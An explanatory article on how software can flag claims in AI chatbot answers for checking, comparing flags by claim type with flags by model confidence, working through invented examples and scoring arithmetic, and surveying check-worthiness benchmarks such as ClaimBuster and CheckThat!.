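# Flagging check-worthy claims in AI answers, compared with relying on the model's confidence

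## Check-worthy claims, confidence scores and where a flag comes from

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in prose, and some of what they write is false. A flag marks a statement in such an answer that the reader or another program should check before relying on it. Flags are commonly based on either the kind of statement or the model's confidence in it. Under the first approach, a court citation or a percentage gets a flag because someone could look it up, however confident the model is. Under the second, a statement gets a flag because some score of the model's confidence in it is low.

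Readers need flags because the wording of an AI answer gives little sign of which claims are doubtful. A person who half remembers a date will often say "sometime in autumn", but models tend not to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score, but only if the guess is specific. The result is a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false, invented or unsupported by its source, written in the same tone as the true statements around it. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper that Illingworth had co-written. The summary said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the paper was a qualitative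 study of poetry workshops and did not cover memory. Illingworth remarks that such a figure "makes a sentence feel checked", and anyone but an author would probably have accepted it.

### The terms

A claim is a single statement in an answer that could be true or false on its own. One answer usually mixes correct claims with incorrect ones. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response with four claims, three of them correct. A reader can't tell from a confidence of 0.7 for the whole response which claim to distrust.

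A claim is verifiable if evidence could in principle support or refute it. Opinions are not verifiable, and advice is not a claim. The extraction rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) do admit attributed views, so they exclude "the law is unfair" but include "the minister called the law unfair". A proper name does not make a sentence verifiable. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) cites the sentence "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now", which names two cartoon characters but contains nothing a fact-checker could look up.

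A check-worthy claim is a verifiable claim that matters enough to be worth checking. The term comes from political fact-checking, and each benchmark (a standard test set with agreed labels) defines "enough" differently. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, assume that people who question a model want to know whether every factual claim in the reply is true, and leave out opinions and obvious facts, such as that the sun rises. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, grade claims by whether they answer the question directly or only add background. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, consider check-worthiness subjective and built their extraction system to identify verifiable content alone.

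A type flag marks a claim as a citation, figure, name or date, whether or not the claim is true. It is an easy way to approximate check-worthiness, but it can mark claims that aren't worth checking and miss others that are.

A confidence estimate is any score of how sure a model is, and there are three usual places to get one:

- **Self-reported confidence** is the probability or wording with which the model states how sure it is. As *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes, a model can give the number along with its answer or rate an answer that someone puts in front of it.
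- **Word probabilities** come from inside the model, which assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) as it writes. Software with access to the model can read them; a person in a chat window cannot.
- **Agreement** comes from asking the same question several times and counting how often the same claim returns.

A model's word probabilities and its stated confidence can disagree about the same claim. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that either may be reliable when the other is not.

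An error detector is a separate classifier or model trained or prompted to identify false or unsupported claims. The one in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* (2025) checks for fabricated names, dates and citations while the answering model is still writing. A type flag would mark names, dates and citations too, but it wouldn't indicate whether each one is fabricated.

### One answer, marked three ways

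The example below is invented, including the law, the court case, the economist and every number. A tenant has asked whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for repainting, and a model replies:

> A deposit is money that a tenant pays up front and gets back if the flat is undamaged. The state's deposit law took effect on 1 July 1996. In *Harrow v. Lindqvist Estates*, the appeal court held that it does not let landlords charge for faded paint. Even so, landlords keep part of the deposit in 38% of tenancies. Petra Vanniken, a housing economist, wrote the first survey of these disputes. Separate accounts for deposits have since made them rarer. The law is still unfair to tenants. Photograph every wall before you hand back the keys.

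Suppose three of these statements are false: the court case does not exist, the true share is 19%, and separate accounts made no difference to the number of disputes. The type flag marks every citation, figure, name and date. The confidence flag marks every claim for which the model reports confidence below 70%. The error detector is a second language model, which also makes mistakes.

| Statement | In fact | Type flag | Self-reported confidence | Error detector |
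|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What a deposit is (common knowledge) | True | – | 99% | – |
| 2. Law in force since 1 July 1996 (date) | True | Flag | 60%, flag | – |
| 3. *Harrow v. Lindqvist Estates* (court case) | False | Flag | 95% | Flag |
| 4. Landlords keep part in 38% of tenancies (percentage) | False | Flag | 55%, flag | – |
| 5. Vanniken wrote the first survey (named researcher) | True | Flag | 85% | Flag |
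| 6. Separate accounts made disputes rarer (causal claim) | False | – | 90% | Flag |
| 7. The law is unfair (opinion) | Neither | – | – | – |
| 8. Photograph every wall (advice) | Neither | – | – | – |

The two main approaches differ most on the court case. The model's confidence in it is 95%, so a confidence-based flag misses it, while the type flag marks it because it is a citation. The type flag misses the causal claim because it has no name, number or date, although a tenant or a legislator might well care whether it is true. The detector catches both claims but misses the wrong percentage and wrongly flags a real survey. These results follow from how the example is set up and are not evidence about which flag is better.

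The table also separates whether a statement can be checked, whether it is likely to be false, and whether anyone will check it, which are easy to confuse. Six of the eight statements can be checked. The type flag doesn't indicate which of the six are likely to be false, so its mark beside the 1996 date doesn't suggest that the date is wrong. Whether anyone will check a statement depends on the tenant. Looking up a court case takes minutes, whereas testing the claim about separate accounts could take a research project.

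### The steps of a flagging layer

A flagging layer is software that sits between the model's answer and its reader. Wang and colleagues divide checking and correcting an answer into eight steps. Flagging a claim requires the first three, and a fourth step passes the flagged claims on.

The software first splits the answer into claims, a process with no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim for each state, but could be split further, down to "California exists". In the invented answer, statement 5 could yield a second claim, that Vanniken is a housing economist. How finely the software splits the answer affects every percentage calculated later, because finer splitting tends to add easy, true claims and so makes the answer look more accurate.

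Next, each claim has to make sense on its own. Statement 6 says that separate accounts "have since made them rarer", which a checker can't use until "them" is replaced with "disputes over tenants' deposits". Missing context can also lead a checker to the wrong verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker who finds Smith opposing rules for healthcare may call it false. When a sentence's meaning is unclear even in context, their system, Claimify, drops the sentence. That caution is sensible in a fact-checking program but risky in a flagging layer, because readers can't tell a dropped sentence from one that passed.

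The next step is to decide which claims are check-worthy. Finding and weighing evidence takes a lot of resources, as Li and colleagues note, and discarding uncheckable material early leaves less work for the later stages. Type flags, a confidence threshold or a model with a written definition of check-worthiness can make the selection.

Finally, the layer sends the selected claims to a person or to an automatic verifier, a program that searches for evidence and compares it with the claim. Niwa and colleagues label the outcome "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". How to interpret "not enough information" depends on the claim. A legal database ought to contain every reported appeal, so finding no trace of *Harrow v. Lindqvist Estates* is close to a refutation, but a failed search for the 38% figure might only mean that the survey is behind a paywall.

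### What "separate from the model" can mean

The simplest separate flag is a rule. *LettucePrevent*, a toolkit for answers that a model writes from supplied documents, includes a text pattern that rejects any number not found in them. A type flag can be even simpler and mark every number.

*HaluGate Sentinel* is a small classifier trained only to decide whether a user's prompt calls for fact-checking. According to its documentation, it "does not check facts itself". vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a system in which the classifier sends factual questions to a separate detector and lets requests for poems or code skip the fact-checking stage. Because the classifier screens whole prompts, something else must choose which claims to check.

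The third option is a second language model, which can either pick out claims of certain kinds or judge whether they are true. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes several ways such a reviewer can be independent: it has not seen the conversation that produced the answer, it has no memory of earlier rounds of review, it has no subordinate role that invites deference, or it is a different model. Song cautions that even using a different model does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer.

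How much this matters is a piece of arithmetic, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out. Let two models judge the same false claims, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that each wrongly accepts. The share that both accept, and that their agreement therefore hides, is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and both models accept only 0.5% of the false claims, so the weaker model exposes nine-tenths of the stronger one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3 the shared portion rises to about 2.5%, and half of those mistakes go through. At worst it reaches 5%, and the second opinion is worth nothing.

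Self-reported confidence is the least independent signal, because the same network produces both the claim and the confidence score. If a model learned something false about a court case during training, its confidence is likely to reflect that false belief. A rule also has gaps, as statement 6 shows, but they are not especially related to the model's errors. A small classifier may fall in between, particularly if its training labels came from a language model.

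If a second language model is asked whether *Harrow v. Lindqvist Estates* is real, a false belief it shares with the model that wrote the answer will mislead it. That belief hardly matters if the second model is only asked whether the sentence contains a court citation. However, telling it to skip common knowledge makes its beliefs matter again, because a model that shares a popular misconception will treat it as common knowledge.

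### How to score a flag

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are of the type being sought. Recall is the share of all claims of that type that get flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

A flag's scores depend on what it is meant to find. In the invented answer, the type flag marks four claims, including two of the three false ones. As a way of finding errors, it has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.57. If the target is instead check-worthy claims, and statements 2 to 6 all qualify, the same four marks have a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89. A flag can therefore have a high F1 on a check-worthiness benchmark and still be mediocre at catching false claims.

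These measures also depend on the threshold. At 70%, the confidence flag catches one of the three errors. At 92%, it marks four claims and catches two errors, which matches the type flag's score, but it still misses the court case. A fair comparison must account for how many claims each flag marks, and a measure called lift is designed to do this.

AUC (the area under a curve that plots errors caught against false alarms) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has three false and three true claims, which make nine pairs of one false and one true claim. The model is less confident in the false claim in five of the nine, so the AUC is 0.56.

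A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, seven in ten of the claims it rates at 70% are true. The model in the example averages 81% confidence on its six verifiable claims but gets only three right, so it is overconfident. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts claims into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of claims in it.

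A well-calibrated model can still rank claims poorly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 because its identical scores can't show which claims to check first. Conversely, subtracting 20 points from every confidence score in the table would change the calibration but leave the AUC at 0.56.

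## How to calculate what a flag is worth

Take a set of claims, some share of which are false. A flag marks part of the set, and its recall is the share of the false claims that it marks. The false claims it marks therefore make up recall × error rate of the whole set. Dividing by the share of the set that the flag marks gives

precision = recall × error rate ÷ share flagged

Marking claims at random would give a precision equal to the error rate, since a random sample has on average the same mix of true and false as the set. Lift compares a flag with that baseline. It is precision divided by the error rate, which simplifies to

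lift = recall ÷ share flagged

Flagging every claim gives perfect recall but a lift of 1, so it doesn't help readers decide which claims to check. The type flag in the tenant's answer also had a lift of 1. It marked four of the six verifiable claims, including two of the three false ones, so its lift was two-thirds divided by two-thirds. Its precision of 0.50 was no higher than the share of verifiable claims that were false.

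A type flag marks citations, figures, names and dates whether or not they are correct, so its precision is the error rate among the claims it marks. Its lift is above 1 only if those claims are wrong more often than the rest, which has to be measured. Because recall can't exceed 1, a flag that marks 40% of claims can have a lift of at most 2.5 (1 / 0.4).

### A hundred claims, ten of them false

In this invented example, a model has written 100 claims, of which ten are false. Forty of the claims are citations, figures, names or dates, and eight of those are false. The model reports low confidence in ten claims, of which four are false.

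| | Type flag | Low-confidence flag |
|---|---|---|
| Claims marked | 40 | 10 |
| False claims among them | 8 | 4 |
| Precision | 20% | 40% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| Lift | 2 | 4 |

The confidence flag has twice the lift of the type flag, so it is the better choice for a reader with time for ten checks. The ten low-confidence claims contain four errors, whereas ten claims picked at random from the type flag's forty contain about two. But the confidence flag misses six errors in claims where the model's confidence is high. A reader with time for forty checks would find eight errors with the type flag. With a higher threshold, the confidence flag could also mark forty claims, but if the six missed errors are spread evenly through the other 90 claims, the thirty extra marks would catch only two of them, for a total of six.

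Both flags would be less precise on a more accurate model. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for programs that detect fabricated references, split the share flagged into true catches and false alarms:

precision = recall × error rate ÷ (recall × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate))

The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the flag wrongly marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise independent tool tested, detected 48% of bad references and wrongly flagged 5% of good ones. At an error rate of 2%, which is considered realistic for conference papers, that gives a precision of about 16%. This is a lift of eight, yet five in six of its flags are false alarms. In the invented example, the type flag wrongly marks 32 of the 90 true claims. If both flags kept the same recall and false-alarm rate but only 2% of claims were false, precision would drop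 from 20% to about 4% for the type flag and from 40% to about 11% for the confidence flag.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because it depends on errors that nobody flagged. The type flag leaves 60 claims unmarked, two of them false. A reader who spot-checks ten of the 60 has a 69% chance of finding neither error, and may conclude that the flag misses nothing. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments, where random partial audits are least informative when a text is mostly correct with a few hidden errors.

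### Adding the person who checks

A flag removes an error only if someone follows it up and the check succeeds:

errors removed = recall × chance of follow-up × chance that the check succeeds

Suppose readers follow up 30% of type flags and 70% of low-confidence flags, and that a check on a false claim succeeds 80% of the time. If the type flag marks 80% of false claims, it removes 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 19% of them. If the confidence flag marks 40%, it removes 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 22%. If a program checks every flagged claim with the same success rate, the type flag removes 64% and the confidence flag 32%.

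The ranking reverses because the type flag catches twice as many errors but requires more checking by people. It comes out ahead whenever its follow-up rate is more than half the confidence flag's, which here means above 35%. An automatic checker follows up every flag, so the two then differ only in recall. The gap in follow-up rates is assumed, but it is plausible because 32 of the 40 claims the type flag marks are correct, and a reader who checks a few and finds no errors has a reason to stop. The readers in the example also do less work with the confidence flag, making 7 checks instead of 12.

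Kim and colleagues give similar advice on citation checkers. They recommend a tool with few false alarms when reviewers have little time and fabrications are rare, and one with high recall when a later stage filters out false alarms or when missing a fabrication would have very serious consequences.

Checks may also succeed more often on some flags than on others. A date is easy to look up, but a claim the model is unsure of may be hard to check because little has been written about it. If checks succeeded 90% of the time on type flags and 60% on low-confidence flags, human readers would remove 22% of errors with the type flag and 17% with the confidence flag, which would reverse the ranking again.

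*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which of a model's answers to review when a reviewer can look at only a fifth of them. The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them with a planted error. One queue ranked the answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The other multiplied that likelihood by how easily the available evidence would allow a correction and by how serious that kind of error is. Both queues left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. But the first queue contained about 43 wrong answers that could be corrected from the evidence, while the second contained 102. As a result, 88% of the wrong answers remained uncorrected with the first queue and 72% with the second.

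The second queue's advantage came largely from wrong numbers. Every planted wrong number could be corrected from its table. None of the answers that overstated a finding's scope could be corrected, and the second queue never reached them. When Park and colleagues weighted the remaining errors by seriousness, the second queue did worse than the first, because serious errors tended to be hard to fix. They also set the correctability and seriousness scores themselves, so the result shows that the order of the queue can matter, but not how much it would matter to real reviewers.

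### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a claim is false, H the harm if someone relies on it when it is false, and C the cost of checking it. Leaving the claim alone costs p × H on average. Checking it costs C whatever the result, and a perfect check removes the harm. The claim is therefore worth checking when

p × H > C

If the check catches a false claim only with probability k, the condition becomes k × p × H > C. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives nearly the same condition for a chain of AI agents that pass work to one another, with a discount for the chance that an agent spoils the work itself. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), light checking finds the obvious errors, and finding more requires recalculation, outside sources or an expert. By the same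 reasoning, each deeper check is worthwhile only if the extra harm it prevents exceeds its extra cost.

Chow's rule, from 1970, covers classifiers that can decline to answer. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), if declining is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. This single confidence threshold works because every error is equally bad. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers errors that aren't equally bad, where the classifier should decline when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from declining. Similarly, a claim is worth checking when p > C ÷ H, so a single confidence threshold is correct only if C ÷ H is the same for every claim. A type flag instead treats every citation or figure as equally likely to be false.

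Deleting a doubtful claim is sometimes better than checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a calibrated score the best policy has two thresholds: reject below the lower one, accept above the upper one, and do a proper check in between. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes, relying on a false claim wastes 60 minutes, and deleting a true one wastes 20. If w is the probability that the claim is true, keeping it wastes 60 × (1 − w) minutes on average and deleting it wastes 20 × w. The choice that takes the least time on average is to delete the claim if w is below 25%, keep it if w is above about 92%, and check it otherwise.

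Whether a draft is worth checking depends on the probability p that it contains a mistake and on the stakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) considers a draft that may contain one mistake, which takes five minutes to find on average, ten to fix and 600 to deal with if it gets through. The first minute of checking has roughly a p ÷ 5 chance of finding the mistake, and saves 590 minutes if it does. Checking is therefore worthwhile if p is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. Showing that a model is accurate enough to skip the check takes a lot of work, because 95% confidence requires 352 checked drafts without a single mistake.

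If the estimate of p is too low, the rule fails in a way that is hard to notice. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes mistakes are ten times rarer than they really are seems to save about 12 minutes a task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed mistakes are counted. A worker who believes they are ten times more common loses only about 7 minutes. Both figures assume that mistakes are frequent enough for the worker to do some checking either way. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A flagging layer that takes an overconfident model's stated confidence at face value will underestimate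 p in the same way.

### Two cases where one signal is not enough

Confidence is an estimate of p, and check-worthiness is mostly a judgement about H. Fact-checkers already use both. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that they often check the most harmful claims first, and that some claims can go without a full check because the stakes are low or their accuracy is nearly certain.

Flagging by confidence alone can pick the wrong claims when some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose a model drafting a legal brief cites a court case with 95% confidence. Even if that confidence is well calibrated, the probability p that the citation is wrong is 5%. Looking up the case takes 5 minutes, and filing a brief that cites a non-existent case might waste 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. The expected harm is 120 minutes, 24 times as long as the check takes, but a rule that flags claims below 70% confidence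 would miss the citation. The same rule would flag the year the client's company was founded if the model were only 60% sure of it. Correcting that year later would take 5 minutes, so the expected harm is 2 minutes and a 5-minute check isn't worth making.

Flagging by check-worthiness alone can waste checking time when error rates vary. Suppose a company report contains 200 equally important figures, each of which takes 4 minutes to check and would take 100 minutes to correct after publication if wrong. A flag based on importance marks them all. The model copied 150 of the figures from a spreadsheet, with an error rate of 1%, and calculated the other 50, with an error rate of 15%. Checking the copied figures takes 600 minutes and prevents an expected 150 minutes of correction, while checking the calculated ones takes 200 minutes and prevents an expected 750. Either a good confidence estimate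 or a type flag that distinguished copied from calculated figures would separate the two groups.

### Combining flags

A claim's type can also be evidence about p. If a model's citations are often false, p should be above 5% for a citation stated with 95% confidence. In the example of 100 claims, the two flags together sort the claims into four groups. The table contains fractions of claims because it assumes that the flags are independent within the true claims and within the false ones.

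| Marked by | Claims | False claims | Chance of being false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flags | 5.3 | 3.2 | 60% |
| Confidence flag only | 4.7 | 0.8 | 17% |
| Type flag only | 34.7 | 4.8 | 14% |
| Neither | 55.3 | 1.2 | 2% |

The harm of an error (H), relative to the burden of a check (C), determines how to combine the flags. If H is three times C, C ÷ H is 33%, and only claims with both flags are worth checking. If H is ten times C, claims with at least one flag are worth checking. If H is a hundred times C, C ÷ H is 1%, and every claim is worth checking, flagged or not.

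Checking every claim that has either flag catches 8.8 of the ten errors if the flags' misses are independent. If the misses overlap as much as possible, the four low-confidence errors are all among the eight that the type flag catches, so the confidence flag adds nothing to recall. If the misses don't overlap at all, the two flags together catch all ten. With miss rates of 20% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the formula given earlier for errors that two models share gives about 1.8 errors missed by both flags, compared with 1.2 if the misses are independent. The correlation may well be low, because a type flag's misses have little to do with the model's confidence, but both flags did miss the claim about separate accounts in the tenant's answer.

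Two confidence estimates from one model are more likely to fail together. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) combines the model's word probabilities with a test of whether its reasoning stays stable when it assumes that the claim is true and then that it is false. If the model is certain but its reasoning is unstable, the system searches the web, which is a sensible way to look for confident errors. On HoVER, a set of claims that require several steps of reasoning, the system with GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.76 on false claims, against 0.66 for FIRE, the closest comparison. However, the system accepts a verdict without searching if the model is both certain and consistent, so it misses errors that pass both tests.

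A separate program trained to estimate confidence may still miss errors that the model makes consistently. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that reads a model's internal state and scores the uncertainty of each phrase. In the paper's illustration, an answer dates Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize to 1901 instead of 1903, and only the year gets a high score. But the program learned to score phrases from how often repeated answers to the same question failed to support them. If every repeated answer had given 1901, the training data would have labelled the wrong year as certain.

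Agreement can even be a warning sign when AI workers rely on the same flawed evidence. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate error rates for nine AI workers voting on a yes-or-no question. A better checker, wrong 2% of the time, can review about a quarter of the verdicts. Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten they all rely on the same flawed evidence. If that evidence makes each worker wrong 80% of the time, reviewing the closest votes leaves 7.9% of final verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1% for reviewing at random. If it makes each worker wrong 90% of the time, reviewing the closest votes leaves 10.0% wrong, which is worse than the 9.4% from random review.

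The unanimous votes cause this. All nine workers are right in about 12% of cases (0.9 × 0.8⁹), and all nine are wrong because of flawed evidence in about 4% (0.1 × 0.9⁹), so roughly a quarter of unanimous verdicts are wrong. If the checker reviews cases in order of how much a review is expected to reduce error, the unanimous votes come first, and only 6.7% of final verdicts are wrong. Ranking cases this way requires an error rate for each size of majority, which someone has to measure by checking a sample of both confident and doubtful verdicts.

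Another way to combine flags is to set a separate confidence threshold for each type of claim. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, tested a version of this on programming and mathematics problems, grouping the model's answers by the resources needed to check them. In one set of programming answers, the group that needed the most had an error rate of 71%, but the uncertainty score barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Separate thresholds for each group raised the share of checks that found an error from 71% to 88% in the best case. In the worst case, on mathematics problems, they lowered it from 52% to 32%, because they used checks in every group when checking the highest-scoring answers overall would have found more errors. Yang therefore recommends trying both methods on a sample with known answers first.

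## Check-worthiness benchmarks built on debates and social media posts

Researchers built the first software for picking out check-worthy claims several years before ChatGPT, to help journalists who have time to check only a few of the statements politicians make in a debate. The benchmarks for such software still consist mostly of statements from debates and online posts. They measure how well a program reproduces human judgements about which claims matter, not how well it catches false ones. The scores may not predict how well a program works on text written by a language model.

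### ClaimBuster and the public-interest test

The first such system was ClaimBuster, from 2015. Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, released the full dataset that grew out of it: 23,533 sentences from the 33 US presidential debates held between 1960 and 2016. They kept only sentences of five words or more by the candidates themselves. Each sentence has one of three labels:

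- **Non-factual**, such as "I think the Head Start program is a great program."
- **Unimportant factual**, such as "I was Governor of Georgia for four years."
- **Check-worthy factual**, such as "My opponent opposed the missile defenses."

A factual sentence is check-worthy if the general public would want to know whether it is true. A type flag can miss check-worthy sentences and mark others that are not check-worthy. The sentence about Georgia contains a name and a number, and anyone could look it up, but few people would care to. The sentence about missile defences is check-worthy even though it has no name, date or figure. The coders labelled 24% of sentences check-worthy, 10% unimportant and 66% non-factual. Flagging every factual sentence would therefore identify the check-worthy ones with about 70% precision.

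Arslan and colleagues collected the labels over 26 months from 405 people, most of them students. About one in ten of the sentences each person saw was a hidden test with a label three experts had already agreed on. The final labels used only votes from the 101 people who did best on these tests, and a sentence normally needed at least two matching votes. People evidently find it easier to say whether a sentence states a fact than whether the fact matters. The first two votes were enough to label 64% of the non-factual sentences but only 35% of the unimportant factual ones, and the most common mistake on the hidden tests was to call an unimportant fact check-worthy.

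### CheckThat!, from 2018 to 2026

CheckThat! is an annual competition for fact-checking software, run as part of the European conference CLEF. *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification* (Atanasova, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018) describes the first edition, in which teams had to predict which sentences in debates and speeches FactCheck.org had challenged. FactCheck.org had challenged only 282 of the 8,946 English sentences, or 3.2%.

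Each program ranked the sentences of a debate from most to least check-worthy, since a fact-checker with limited time would start at the top. The rankings were scored by average precision. For each check-worthy sentence, this measure takes the fraction of sentences down to that point in the list that are check-worthy, then averages those fractions. If a debate has two check-worthy sentences and a program ranks them first and fourth, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. The best official entry averaged 0.13 across the debates and speeches, and the best unofficial one averaged 0.18. A random order scored 0.05, and a simple baseline based on short word sequences scored 0.12.

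The 2019 edition again used debates and speeches for this task, according to *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat! Lab* (2021). *CheckThat! at CLEF 2020* (2020) explains that the main focus then moved to social media. In 2021, teams ranked tweets in five languages as well as debate sentences. From 2022, the published results for English are F1 scores, which measure yes-or-no decisions about each text instead of the order of a ranked list. CheckThat! Lab's *Task 1* (2023) added tweets with images and a set that mixed tweets with debate sentences.

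The 2024 edition used tweets in Arabic and Dutch and debate sentences in English. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best F1 on the check-worthy class was 0.80 in English, 0.73 in Dutch and 0.57 in Arabic. The FactFinders team won in English with Llama 2 7B, a small open model that it trained on the competition's data. The English data came from ClaimBuster, so by then the competition had replaced fact-checkers' choices with the public-interest test in English.

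No later edition has had a check-worthiness task. The 2025 tasks covered subjectivity, fact-checking, retrieval and claim normalization (rewriting an untidy post as a plain claim). *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes one team's entry for normalization. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) list three tasks for 2026: finding the scientific paper that a post alludes to, verifying claims about numbers and times, and writing a complete fact-checking article. They single out numerical claims partly because a number can make a false claim seem credible. They still treat check-worthiness as the first step of fact-checking and note that experts have repeatedly stressed its importance, so the task's absence doesn't mean they consider it unimportant.

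### Journalists' choices and annotators' questions

The labels in these benchmarks come from two sources. One is professional fact-checkers' choices of what to check. These are real decisions by experts, but they provide little information about the sentences the experts didn't check. After a debate, reporters at the fact-checking site PolitiFact write about a few of the claims, and the training data for the 2021 debate task treated every other sentence as not check-worthy. Nakov, Da San Martino and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims*, acknowledge that many of those labels are wrong. For the test debates, they also looked for sentences that matched a claim PolitiFact had already verified. In the test set, 5.6% of sentences were labeled check-worthy, compared with 1.0% in the training set.

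Different organisations also choose different claims. The four general-election debates of 2016 contain 5,415 sentences. The 2018 competition used labels from FactCheck.org alone, which had selected 167 of them, or 3%. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) combined the choices of nine outlets for the same debates and counted 880, or 16%. ClaimBuster's coders, who were not choosing claims to write articles about, marked 24% of the sentences they read. A program that agreed perfectly with the nine outlets would therefore appear to flag far too many sentences if it were scored against FactCheck.org's choices.

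Such choices also mix the three questions that a flag should keep separate. Atanasova and colleagues gave the positive label to claims whose accuracy FactCheck.org had challenged. To get that label, a claim had to be checkable, and a journalist had to doubt it and find time to write about it. A program trained on these labels may learn something about which claims are false, but nobody can tell how much. ClaimBuster's public-interest test, by contrast, does not consider whether a claim is true.

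The other source is annotators who answer a series of questions about each post. In the 2021 competition, the questions included whether the post contained a verifiable factual claim, could cause harm and was of general interest. The annotators then decided whether the post was check-worthy. Every post gets a judgement this way, but the annotators don't always agree.

*Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024) compiles published figures for annotator agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the COVID-19 tweets in the 2022 competition, agreement was 0.75 on whether a tweet made a factual claim and 0.70 on whether it was check-worthy. Agreement was 0.47 for environmental claims by companies and 0.41 for claims in news articles about COVID-19. The datasets use different statistics, so small differences between these figures mean little.

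ClaimBuster has no published agreement figure. Its best coders mislabelled only 5% of the hidden test sentences, but Arslan and colleagues had picked those coders for doing well on hidden tests. *A Context-Aware Approach* notes that ClaimBuster's makers discarded about 60% of the sentences in an early version because the coders disagreed. Dropping disputed sentences makes a benchmark easier, since the remaining sentences are the ones people found obvious to label.

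### From word counts to prompts

The original ClaimBuster was a support vector machine, a kind of statistical classifier. Its inputs included word frequencies, parts of speech, sentiment and the names of people and places. Some early competing systems also used hand-written rules. For example, one team in 2018 overrode its classifier for sentences with a question mark or the phrase "thank you".

By 2020 the leading teams were fine-tuning encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which means training them further on labelled examples. An encoder is a fairly small language model that turns a text into numbers, from which a final layer predicts the label. Fine-tuning works well, but if an editor changes the definition of check-worthiness, someone has to label new examples and train the model again. With a prompted model, the editor only has to rewrite the instructions.

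Majer and Šnajder tested whether the guidelines given to human annotators would work as prompts for a language model. They wrote prompts of four lengths, from a bare question ("Does the following sentence contain a check-worthy claim?") to the full guidelines with examples. On ClaimBuster, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 rose from 0.81 with the bare question to 0.93 with the full guidelines, compared with 0.94 for a fine-tuned BERT. On environmental claims, it did best with a short definition, at 0.77, and dropped to 0.60 with the full guidelines. On the COVID-19 news articles, the bare question worked best. Guidelines that help people can evidently worsen a model's results, so each version needs to be tested on labelled examples.

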